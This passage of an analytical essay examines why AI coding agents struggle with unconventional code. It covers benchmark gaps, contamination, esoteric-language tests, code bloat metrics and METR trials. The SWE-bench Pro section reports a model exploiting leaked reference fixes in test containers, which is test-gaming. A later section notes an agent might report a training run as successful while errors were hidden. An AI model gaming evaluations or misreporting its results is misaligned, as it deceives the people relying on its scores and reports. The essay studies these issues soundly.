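Every model did worse on the commercial set. However, Claude Opus 4.6's gap was only 4.8 points, and its commercial score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so its true gap could be zero. GPT-5.4's gap of 15.7 points is too large to be explained by the margin of error.

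Some published comparisons make the gap look much bigger. The 2025 public scores in the table come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page also reports public runs with 250 turns and no spending limit, in which Sonnet 4 solved 42.7%. Morph's table lists that figure beside Sonnet 4's commercial score of 9.1%, which implies a relative drop of 79%, compared with 48% using the capped public score. Loosening the limits raised Sonnet 4's score on the same public tasks by 25 points, more than any gap between public and commercial code in the table.

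The relative drops are mostly smaller in 2026 than in 2025, but this doesn't prove that newer models cope better with private code. A model's relative drop can shrink simply because it solves more tasks of every kind. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the relative drop fell from 39% to 27%, but the gap grew from 10.2 to 15.7 percentage points. For both models, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about 1.9 times as high on public tasks as on commercial ones.

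Answers leaked during the test may also have affected the 2026 scores. Morph describes a report that the benchmark's containers contained each repository's full history, including the reference fix. In a sample of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this 21% of the time when it ran in mini-swe-agent, the software Scale used for the four 2026 models in the table. The maintainers closed the report in March 2026, but Scale has not published which version produced its scores. If the commercial containers had the same fault, the leak would have raised both scores and made the gap look smaller.

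The commercial tasks may also be harder for reasons other than novelty. Deng and colleagues designed the unpublished open-source set to mirror the public one, but they don't say this of the commercial set. On the public set, scores varied widely between repositories. Every model solved less than 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while certain models solved more than 50% in others. With only 11 public and 18 commercial codebases, a few difficult ones could move the average by several points. The published margins of error don't reflect this because they are calculated as if the tasks were independent. Models also tended to do better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript, so a different mix of languages could also produce a gap.

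The quality of the task descriptions matters even more. Scale's staff rewrote each issue, listed its requirements and named any new functions the tests used. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and function names from public tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Some of that loss came from tests rejecting valid solutions. Still, the code was the same in both conditions, and each model's relative drop was larger than any in the table.

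OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified. OpenAI's probes found some contamination in Pro, but less than in Verified, and no model recited a complete fix. OpenAI later retracted the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct work, and others have tests that accept incomplete work. The estimate covers only the public set. If the commercial set has a different share of broken tasks, that would also affect the gap between scores on the two sets.

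According to Morph, Scale released a checked public set of 642 tasks in September 2026. Anthropic has reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Scale's commercial leaderboard had no score for that model or for GPT-6 Astra, so the size of the gap is unknown for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Tasks newer than the training data

Continuously refreshed benchmarks deal with contamination by adding tasks that didn't exist when developers trained the model. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects these tasks automatically from GitHub. It runs every model five times with the same prompts and the same simple agent software, so that differences in score reflect the models rather than the tools around them. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) lists SWE-bench-Live as another benchmark of this type.

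Researchers can estimate the drop by comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. But the later tasks may be harder, so an older model with a cutoff before both groups of tasks can serve as a control. Suppose a new model scores 60% on the earlier tasks and 45% on the later ones, while the older model scores 40% and 30%. Both scores fall by a quarter, so harder tasks would explain the whole drop. If only the new model's score fell, contamination would be the more likely cause.

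The comparison is also valid only for a limited time, because a task that is new to one model may be in the next one's training data. The refreshed set therefore needs new tasks regularly, so results from different versions of it are based on different tasks.

A new task can still involve familiar code. A model can't have memorized the fix for a Django bug from last month, but Django's structure and conventions appear throughout its training data. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks in 91 open-source repositories. Its creators wrote the solutions themselves and never merged them into the projects, so the solutions don't appear in the projects' public histories. This is a strong safeguard against contamination, but the repositories are still public. A high score would therefore show that a model can solve new problems in public code, whereas Karpathy described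 a different situation.

Library updates come closer to testing unfamiliarity over time than a simple comparison of old and new tasks does, because the unchanged functions in LibEvoBench act as a control for difficulty.

Another approach is to write new tasks that closely match old ones. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a study that did this for a well-known set of school maths problems and found that some models scored up to 8% worse on the new version. The paper's own benchmark keeps the problems the same and changes the programming language.

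### The same problems in rare languages

EsoLang-Bench has 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers, applying a simple cipher or finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program must pass all six tests to count as a solution. Sharma and Chopra asked five models to solve the problems in Python and JavaScript, then in five esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. They used the number of GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name as a rough measure of its rarity.

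| Language | How it works | Tagged repositories | Best score by prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary programming language | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Execution moves around a two-dimensional grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Programs combine functions without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
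| Shakespeare | Programs take the form of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, 11.2% in Befunge-98, which is a relative drop of 89%. It received feedback from the language's interpreter (the program that runs the code) and had up to five attempts at each problem. No model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter in any of the five languages. All the prompts included full documentation for the language, and adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

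These results are difficult to attribute to rarity alone, since the languages are awkward by design. For example, this Brainfuck program prints the letter A:

```text
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

To print the letter A, a Brainfuck program can set one memory cell to 8, use it to add 8 to the next cell eight times, and then add 1 to reach 65, the code for A. Python needs only `print("A")`. The Brainfuck version takes much more work, as it would for most human programmers.

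Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty can't be the main explanation. They point out that AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and found new algorithms, and that models do well in languages such as Rust that have less public code than Python. But a system that can prove a hard theorem may still make mistakes when tracking hundreds of memory cells by hand, and Rust, unlike Brainfuck, was designed for practical use. The researchers acknowledge that proper evidence would require an invented language with controlled difficulty and varying amounts of training data.

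Their own numbers don't follow rarity closely either. They group Befunge-98 with Brainfuck as better-represented languages and Whitespace with the rarest, although Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories. The types of error are more informative. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually ran but gave wrong results, whereas most of its programs in the other three languages had syntax errors and didn't run.

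Performance drops less in less exotic languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) notes that models generally do worse in languages such as Lua, R and Racket than in Python or Java, but that large models still generalize reasonably well to them. The paper itself studies languages with almost no public code. It translates existing programming problems into these languages, so the tasks stay the same, and treats a model's score in a language like Lua as a rough upper limit for its score in them.

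Resemblance to a known language also matters. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment with Pyth, a compressed relative of Python, in which adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. The examples may have helped much more than in Befunge-98 because they let the models use their knowledge of Python.

### When agents could run the code

In those tests the models answered prompts, and even the version with interpreter feedback allowed only a few rounds. EsoLang-Bench's website reports that in the first trials with coding agents, the agents were about twice as accurate as models that were only prompted, with Codex reaching 13.8% in Brainfuck.

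*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then tested six agents on the same 80 problems in four of the languages, with much more freedom. The agents could edit files, keep them from one problem to the next and run code as often as they liked. Each agent could submit a program to the hidden tests up to three times per problem.

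| Agent | Average over four rare languages | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, xhigh effort | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

GPT-5.4 had averaged only about 5% in these four languages with five rounds of feedback. The model was the same, so the improvement came from how it could work. The gap between Python and these languages nearly disappeared for the strongest agent but was still close to 90% for the weakest. Kimi K2.5 came within three points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so a good score on familiar code was a poor predictor of how an agent would do in these languages.

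The agents' logs show how they did it. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly avoided writing the language. They wrote Python programs that generated it, a technique the researchers call metaprogramming. At its simplest, it looks like this:

```python
print("+" * 65 + ".")    # outputs a Brainfuck program that prints A
```

A real generator would also name memory cells and build reusable pieces for arithmetic, so the Python code handles details that are easy to lose track of in Brainfuck. In one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed.

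When the researchers banned generators and the agents had to write Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29 (36%), and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. The best models reach 100% in Python. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those written in Python, so the benefit came from using a familiar language.

This trick would have been little use for nanochat. A Brainfuck program only has to run correctly, so it can be 24,500 bytes long. Karpathy wanted nanochat's code itself to be short and readable, so an agent could not have used a generator to avoid writing the unfamiliar part.

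Results in the other two languages weaken the idea that rare code is the main obstacle. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Whitespace and Shakespeare, where successful programs were often simple enough to write directly. Once the agent could run its code, Brainfuck was harder than Shakespeare, even though Brainfuck has 2,028 tagged repositories and Shakespeare has 11. At that point, the risk of a small mistake ruining a program seems to have mattered more than the number of existing examples.

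The researchers gave three of the weaker agents a written description of the generator strategy, but it was not enough. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems with the description and 64 with a small library of working helper code. The library raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5's only from 4 to 7. Extra runs of the interpreter also mainly helped agents that were already making progress. Documentation made a clearer difference for Ashik and colleagues' updated Python libraries, perhaps because the models already knew the language around the new function.

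### Separating novelty from difficulty

Unfamiliar code tends to be harder in other ways too. A private codebase may have few explanations and many undocumented dependencies, and an unpopular language may have poor tools and confusing error messages. A fair test would vary only how common the code is. Study designs differ in how close they come to this.

| Comparison | Kind of unfamiliarity | What stays the same | What else may change |
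|---|---|---|---|
| Public and commercial sets of SWE-bench Pro | Private conventions, perhaps structure | Type of task | Repositories, languages, quality of tests |
| Tasks before and after a training cutoff | Often none, sometimes library versions | Type of task | The bugs and the repositories |
| Changed and unchanged functions in LibEvoBench | Library | Library and its versions | Complexity of the functions |
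| Python and esoteric languages | Language | Problems and tests | How hard the language is to write |
| Problems translated into less common languages | Language | Problems | Quality of the language's tools |
| Python and ThonPy | Language, through one altered rule | Problems and almost all the syntax | Extra work to adjust list positions |

Only the comparisons between languages use exactly the same problems for familiar and unfamiliar code. ThonPy, the version of Python that counts from 1, comes closest to changing familiarity alone, because it is barely harder than Python. Models did consistently worse with it, which supports the view that unfamiliarity itself lowers performance. The SWE-bench Pro comparison is more realistic but is weaker evidence about the cause, and the true size of its gap could be anywhere from close to zero to the full drop in the table.

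None of these benchmarks tests code like nanochat's, which uses an ordinary language but has an unusual structure. The commercial set of SWE-bench Pro may contain some such code, but its scores can't isolate the effect of unusual structure without a measure of how conventional each codebase is. The comparisons also don't test new underlying ideas, which benchmarks built from research papers cover.

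A direct test would compare two versions of the same program, one arranged conventionally and the other unusually, with the same behaviour and equally good documentation. Agents would make the same changes to both versions and face the same tests. SWE-Bench ProMax, described in *SWE-at-Scale*, may already provide some of the material. Its 170 tasks are built from real commits that reorganized code without changing what it did, so each has a before and an after version. Researchers could have programmers rate which version is more conventional, then compare how well agents extend each one. This would cover only part of Karpathy's complaint, because an agent could pass every test and still leave code he would delete.

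## Why agents add code nobody asked for

Karpathy's second complaint was that agents padded nanochat with code he didn't want. He told Patel that they were "way too over-defensive" and "kept trying to make a production code base", although he was happy with the assumptions his code relied on. Excess code includes error handling for cases that can't arise, fallback values, near-copies of existing functions, and abstractions used only once. A benchmark that only runs tests will rarely detect it, because a program can pass with the extra code in it.

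### An error handler that hides the error

nanochat first pretrains a model and saves its weights to a file. A later stage loads that file and trains the model for conversation, on the assumption that the first stage has finished. In a simplified, invented version, loading takes two lines:

```python
def load_weights(model, path):
    model.load_state_dict(torch.load(path))
```

If the file is missing, Python raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless other code catches it. The message names the missing file, and the user can correct the path in a minute. An agent making a small change nearby might turn the function into this:

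```python
def load_weights(model, path):
    try:
        model.load_state_dict(torch.load(path))
    except Exception as e:
        print(f"Warning: could not load weights ({e}), continuing")
```

Now a mistyped path produces one warning among hundreds of lines of output, and the program trains a model from random weights. Nothing crashes, and the model's error goes down during training, as it would for almost any untrained model. The user pays for the GPU time, gets a chatbot that produces nonsense, and then has to find out why.

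In other programs the second version would be better. An online shop shouldn't go down because one product photo is missing, so its programmers catch the error and show a blank square. The right choice depends on who runs the program and what they want to happen when something goes wrong, and two lines of code contain little information about either.

Days before he released nanochat, Karpathy (2025) posted on X that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He called exceptions a normal part of healthy development and jokingly asked people to sign a petition for "improved rewards" when they occur. Another user replied that recent models insert fake values so that a function never fails. A fake value is worse than the warning above because it can pass for a real result.

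### Measuring the excess

Programmers call low-quality code produced in bulk "slop". *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how it builds up when agents extend their own programs. The study tested 15 agents on 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, and later for three more languages. If it built Python into every part of the first version, it has a lot to rewrite. At each stage the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

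The researchers used two measures, both of which run from 0 to 1. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other code in the program. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

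erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 16, and eight functions of 25 lines with complexity 4. The big function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. The small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 160 together, so erosion is 160 / 320 = 0.5.

For comparison, the researchers applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories.

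| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| All 473 repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Repositories with at least 10,000 GitHub stars | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| All agents | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. The agents' code also got worse as they extended it, with erosion rising in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a small shared function would have been enough. Across all the runs, duplication nearly doubled, while wasteful patterns, which were there from the start, became only 0.3% more frequent per line.

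The comparison with human code is rough. The researchers based their 137 patterns partly on verbose code they had seen and on social media complaints, so the patterns may match agents' habits better than people's. But erosion, which doesn't use those patterns, was still twice as high for agents. The agents' programs were also small and new, whereas many of the repositories had been maintained for years. Neither measure counts needless error handling separately, so we can't tell from these figures how common Karpathy's try/catch blocks are.

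Counting duplicated lines also doesn't show whether a project would accept the code. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test this, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Maintainers of 36 open-source repositories wrote its 150 tasks and decided, for each task, which faults would stop them from merging a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets, such as readability. Some tasks limit the number of files changed or the net growth in lines, so an agent can fail by adding too much.

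One task asked for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. If someone later changed the function to write to a file, every line after the first would still go to the screen. A test suite would have missed this problem because the output was correct. Under the maintainer's criteria, it was a reason to reject the change, though some programmers would find that harsh.

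In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest on the main set of 100 tasks, at 34.3%. By the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced stricter design criteria and larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

A FrontierCode score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of attempts avoided every fault that would block a merge, since no change can score above 100%. The true share is probably higher. Incorrect code also lowers the score, so we can't tell from it how often excess code was to blame. But the score does show that the best models of late 2026 still often fall short of what maintainers want.

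### Pretraining or reinforcement learning

Karpathy's post pointed to reinforcement learning, but pretraining is another plausible cause. A lot of public code runs websites and company services, where programmers have good reason to catch errors. A model trained on that code could tend to add the same error handling to a teaching project, just as it expected a DDP wrapper.

The figures for human code suggest that this explanation is incomplete. If agents only reproduced typical public code, their programs would be about as verbose as public repositories, but they are more than twice as verbose. Erosion also varies widely between models from different companies. It averaged 0.49 for GPT-5.5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7, although their developers probably pretrained them on much the same public code. Later training could explain the difference, and so could the agent software, since Orlanski and colleagues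 ran each model in its own company's agent.

Reinforcement learning could favour defensive code because such code seldom fails a test. Most tests supply valid input, which never reaches the error handler. Others supply bad input to check that the program copes, and there a handler may help. It does harm only if a test requires an exception, or if it hides a problem that a test would have caught. A simple model of the trade-off is:

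expected reward = chance of passing the tests − λ × lines of code

Here λ is the penalty for each line of code. Suppose a three-line handler raises the chance of passing by 0.001. If λ is zero, training slightly favours the handler. If λ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.003, which outweighs the gain, so training discourages the handler. When λ is zero, training neither encourages nor removes padding that has no effect on the tests, because such padding appears about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones. The model therefore keeps whatever padding habit it learned in pretraining.

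This explanation fits the complaints, but it is a conjecture about training rewards, which the main laboratories don't publish. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model, penalizing unnecessary code in only one, and comparing what they write. Orlanski and colleagues tested finished models, so their results show that models write unnecessary code but not which stage of training causes it.

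Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make code less acceptable. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning raised the score of an existing model, Kimi K3, from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. But the improvement may have come from correctness alone, and Cognition made both the resulting model and the benchmark. On FrontierCode 2.0, the resulting model scored only 23.9%.

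### Simplifying microGPT

At a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in April 2026, Karpathy said he had come to trust agents with far more of his code since December, but still found what they wrote "very bloated", with a lot of copying and brittle abstractions. His example was microGPT, a project in which he tried to make training a language model as simple as possible (Sequoia Capital's transcript, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026).

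He repeatedly asked a model to simplify the program further, but said "it just can't". He said it felt like being "outside of the RL circuits", meaning outside the kinds of work that reinforcement learning had strengthened. He guessed that training includes no reward for aesthetics, or not a good enough one. He saw no fundamental obstacle and thought the labs just hadn't done it yet.

microGPT is a harder case than nanochat. The agents that padded nanochat added code nobody had requested, whereas here Karpathy explicitly asked for less. But he didn't name the models or describe a simplification they had missed. The last steps toward a minimal program are hard for people too, because every remaining line does something. His account therefore can't separate a missing reward from the difficulty of the task.

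A laboratory could easily reward short code, because a script can count the lines and confirm that the program still trains a model to the same level. But putting several statements on one line and giving every variable a one-letter name also shortens Python, while making it harder to read. A penalty on length alone might produce code like this instead of the simplicity Karpathy wanted.

### 75,000 lines in 35 hours

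Armin Ronacher found both sprawling and cramped code in the work of GPT-6 Astra. Ronacher created Flask, a popular tool for building websites in Python, and has worked on CPython, the standard version of Python. *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a weekend experiment in which he had Astra build a modified Python. He wanted virtual threads, which are lightweight tasks that run side by side, and lexical scoping, a stricter rule about where in a program a variable can be used. Astra planned the work, kept notes and assigned tasks to other agents without supervision.

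Ronacher stopped the experiment after 35 hours and concluded that it had delivered "absolutely nothing of value". By then, the agents had exchanged about 1,400 messages and made 79 commits (saved sets of changes), which added a net 75,000 lines, or roughly 950 per commit. He estimated the cost at about $1,200 at OpenAI's prices for developers, but gave conflicting figures of 4 billion and 1 billion for the tokens used.

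He published samples of the code. One part of the modified Python kept a set of functions in a list and called them by position:

```python
_task_accelerator[6](task)
```

A reader can't tell from this line what the seventh function does. Nearby lines call other functions in the list by the numbers 1, 5 and 8. In the C code, one function used numbers up to 72 to choose between operations. It started as a test helper, but by the end other code depended on it. Some of the tests had hardly any of the usual spacing. Even the task names in the agents' notes became too complicated, going from 1 and 2 to "8b2c2b3".

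Ronacher suspects that the cramped style comes from the short scripts Astra writes to edit files and run commands. Nobody keeps those scripts, so it makes sense to train a model to write them in as few tokens as possible, and he thinks the style spread to code that people do keep. Two of the badly spaced tests used about 10% fewer tokens than the same tests with normal formatting. He also presumes that training rewards finishing long tasks and does little to penalize bad code, which would help explain why Astra kept going.

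The agents Karpathy complained about, which were working on nanochat, wrote what most programmers would have written. Astra instead added C to CPython in a style that Ronacher says doesn't exist there, even though CPython's code is public and well known. A tendency to copy common patterns can't easily explain that. A reward for using few tokens is a more plausible cause, but Ronacher was guessing about Astra's training.

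His experiment was extreme, and he called prompting a model this way "stupid". He didn't give the same task to another model, although he says similar experiments with earlier models usually ended sooner and left software he could follow. He ran into the same problems in ordinary work with Astra. The lack of supervision therefore had a large effect on the amount of code, 75,000 lines, but probably a smaller one on its style.

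### Asking for less code

Programmers who find agents' code bloated can ask for leaner code. Orlanski and colleagues tested such a request on three OpenAI models, using a prompt that lists wasteful habits to avoid. In the table, a stage counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier stages.

| Model and prompt | Stages solved | Verbosity | Erosion | Cost per stage |
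|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, basic | 11.2% | 0.46 | 0.64 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, lean code | 11.2% | 0.31 | 0.42 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4, basic | 10.7% | 0.33 | 0.51 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, lean code | 9.2% | 0.24 | 0.28 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, basic | 14.8% | 0.32 | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, lean code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

With the instruction, GPT-5.5's verbosity came close to the human average of 0.19, and its erosion fell below the human average of 0.34. These models can evidently write much leaner code than they do by default, so much of the excess is habit. The scores may overstate the improvement, though, if the habits listed in the instruction overlap with the 137 patterns that count toward verbosity.

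With the prompt, the code started out leaner, but on average it still got worse about as fast as it did without the prompt as the agents extended it. Only GPT-5.4's code improved from the first stage to the last. This fits the earlier finding that agents begin with wasteful code and then add repetition. An instruction can improve each new piece of code, but avoiding repetition also means reorganizing code from earlier stages, and an agent can solve the current stage without doing so.

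GPT-5.5 also solved fewer stages with the prompt, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. Some of the apparent padding may have been helping it pass tests, as the simple reward model would predict. But a prompt to write a plan first removed less of the excess and lowered GPT-5.5's success further, to 8.2%, so extra instructions of any kind may have interfered with its work. The baseline results also come from each model's best run, which could exaggerate the loss.

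Neither prompt had the agent get a program working and then go back in a separate review to delete what the program didn't need. Such a review should catch duplicated functions, since an agent can search for them. The agent would have more trouble with the error handler in `load_weights`, because it would need to know that the author wants the program to stop on an error. The author can say so in one sentence. The person who replied to Karpathy about fake values reported doing this, telling models that errors are good and that they shouldn't avoid them.

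Written guidance has limits too. FrontierCode tasks come with the project's own guidelines on testing and style, and even the best models often fall short. Karpathy's requests to simplify microGPT were in effect a series of review passes, and they failed. These findings and the SlopCodeBench results suggest that instructions can bring padded code closer to what people usually write, but there is much less evidence that they can produce code as spare as Karpathy wanted.

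### If agents maintain the code

Another reply is that bloat matters less if people no longer read the code. Ronacher considers much of Astra's code bad by human standards, but wonders whether it might be "objectively good" for a codebase that only agents write and need to understand.

This doesn't help with nanochat, which Karpathy wrote for students to read. For other software, Ronacher (2026) argues in *The Tower Keeps Rising* that large projects depend on people sharing an understanding of the system, including what its concepts mean and which assumptions must hold. Much of that understanding is unwritten, and people build it partly by reading one another's code and explaining their changes. If only agents can follow the code, people may still be able to request features but will find it harder to agree on how the system should change.

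Whether bloat hinders the agents themselves is less clear. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, and the share of stages where agents passed the tests of basic functions fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Worsening code may have contributed, but the later stages may also have been harder, and the programs were larger by then.

The leaner programs offer a better comparison, because the agents faced the same stages with less unnecessary code. They solved no more stages and spent more money on each one. This somewhat supports the view that agents can cope with bloat, at least over the three to eight stages of these problems. Ronacher's agents worked on their own code for much longer and produced nothing useful, but their task was also far more ambitious.

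Hidden errors are a problem whether a person or an agent maintains the code. If the original `load_weights` can't find its file, an agent that runs the program sees an exception with the file's name and can correct the path. With the defensive version, the run finishes normally, and the agent may well report that training succeeded unless it notices the warning or talks to the chatbot.

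## How agents misread what the author wants

Karpathy's third complaint was that agents misunderstood his code. "They kept thinking I'm writing normal code, and I'm not," he told Patel. His code relied on assumptions that suited the project, and an agent could learn them only from the repository or from him.

### What a repository leaves out

A repository shows what its author did but rarely why. An agent that finds something odd has to guess whether the author meant it. Oddities in public code are often oversights, so a model trained on that code has some reason to correct them.

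The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and researchers call this kind of knowledge tacit. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing tacit knowledge inside organizations, lists workplace examples such as the reasons behind design decisions and the memory of past failures. People sometimes hide what they know, but more often they are too busy to write it down.

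The examples below are invented, but they would suit a project like nanochat.

| Missing information | What the author knows | Wrong edit |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about inputs | Every GPU receives the same number of examples | The agent gives a few leftover examples to the last GPU |
| Rejected alternatives | An extra step made training unstable, so the author deleted it | The agent notices that the usual step is missing and adds it |
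| Style | Two scripts repeat six lines so that students can read each one from top to bottom | The agent moves the lines into a shared function |
| What may break | Nobody needs last month's saved models, so their format can change | The agent adds code to support both formats |

The first edit does the most damage, because a plain average of the GPUs' gradients is correct only when each GPU has the same number of examples. Suppose one GPU has eight examples with an average gradient of 1, and another has two with an average gradient of 6. The plain average is 3.5, but the average over all ten examples is (8 × 1 + 2 × 6) / 10 = 2. The program would still run and the model would still learn, so the author might not notice the error for weeks.

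The third edit would look like an improvement to most reviewers because it removes duplication. An example of the second row is DDP, the synchronization tool that agents kept proposing for nanochat, which Karpathy had considered and decided he didn't need. A short comment could prevent any of these edits, but the author would have to foresee the mistake.

*PRAXIS* (2026) describes a real failure of this kind. The agent's code had to follow an agreement between components that appeared nowhere in the task, the function's signature or the source code it depended on. Nothing the agent could see gave it a reason to look further, so it submitted well-formed code with full confidence, and the code failed every test.

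### A payment bug in an ordinary web app

Agents also miss unstated requirements in ordinary code. Karpathy (2026) gave an example from MenuGen in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, the talk in which he discussed microGPT. MenuGen, a web app he vibe-coded, takes a photo of a restaurant menu and shows pictures of the dishes. Users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe, a payment service.

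The agent had to connect each payment to a user, and it did so by email address. In simplified form, the code would look something like this:

```python
user = find_user(email=payment.email)
user.credits += payment.credits
```

Matching Stripe payments to Google accounts by email address works if the customer uses the same address for both. If they sign in with a personal address and pay with a work address, the app takes their money and they get no credits. If the work address belongs to someone else's account, that person gets the credits. Karpathy wanted the app to give every user a permanent ID and attach it to everything, including payments.

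Web apps with a login and a payment page are among the most common kinds of software, so unfamiliar code can't explain this bug. The agent didn't need private knowledge of the project either, because any programmer would assume that credits must go to the person who paid for them, even if Karpathy never wrote that down. The agent missed that the two email addresses could differ. Matching by email is a plausible shortcut, and a developer who uses one address for everything would not find the bug in a quick test.

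This is a single anecdote, Karpathy didn't name the model, and an inexperienced programmer could have made the same mistake. He compared agents to interns and concluded that people have to stay in charge of the specification. He recommended writing a very detailed specification with the agent, then letting it write most of the code. But even a long specification can omit email addresses if nobody thinks of the customer who has two.

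### Typing the first letters

Karpathy told Patel that placing the cursor and typing a few letters for autocomplete had "very high information bandwidth" compared with describing the code in English.

A rough calculation shows why so few keystrokes can be enough. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. nanochat has about 8,300 lines, so placing the cursor on one of them supplies log₂ 8,300 ≈ 13 bits. Suppose the model gives the line he wants a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming next there. Singling it out takes another log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. A typed letter supplies at most log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, so three letters could be enough, though it may take a few more in practice because some letters are much more likely than others.

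An equivalent request in English might read, "In the optimizer's step function, average the gradients across GPUs before the update, and don't add a DDP wrapper." That is about 115 characters. The agent then has to find the right function and work out what "before the update" refers to.

Autocomplete's larger advantage may be that the author doesn't have to put his assumptions into words. A request to an agent contains only what he thought to mention. When autocomplete suggests code that breaks an unstated assumption, he can notice the problem and reject the suggestion after reading two lines. With an agent, he may not discover the problem until it has edited six files.

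For boilerplate, though, prompting an agent is far faster than typing the first letters of several hundred ordinary lines for autocomplete to finish. The model can fill in the rest of a request like "Add a login page" because the author wants roughly what everyone else has. Autocomplete also requires a person who already knows where the code goes and how it should begin. Karpathy knew this for his Python code, but much less so for his Rust.

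### METR's trials with experienced developers

Karpathy didn't time himself, but METR, which classified the speedrun records, timed other programmers who knew their code well. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in repositories they already worked on. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, and the developers recorded how long the work took. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

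Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still estimated that it had saved them 20%.

METR's paper names five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They also knew their repositories very well, which left less for a tool to add. The repositories were large and complex, and the AI's output was often unreliable. The fifth factor was implicit repository context, METR's term for unwritten knowledge that the developers had and the tools didn't use. That supports Karpathy's complaint, but METR didn't vary the amount of unwritten knowledge from task to task, so the trial can't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from this factor.

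METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude from the result that AI tools were useless in general, even though it had found in other research that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Those test tasks presumably depend less on knowing a particular repository.

The 2025 figure is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories.

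| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
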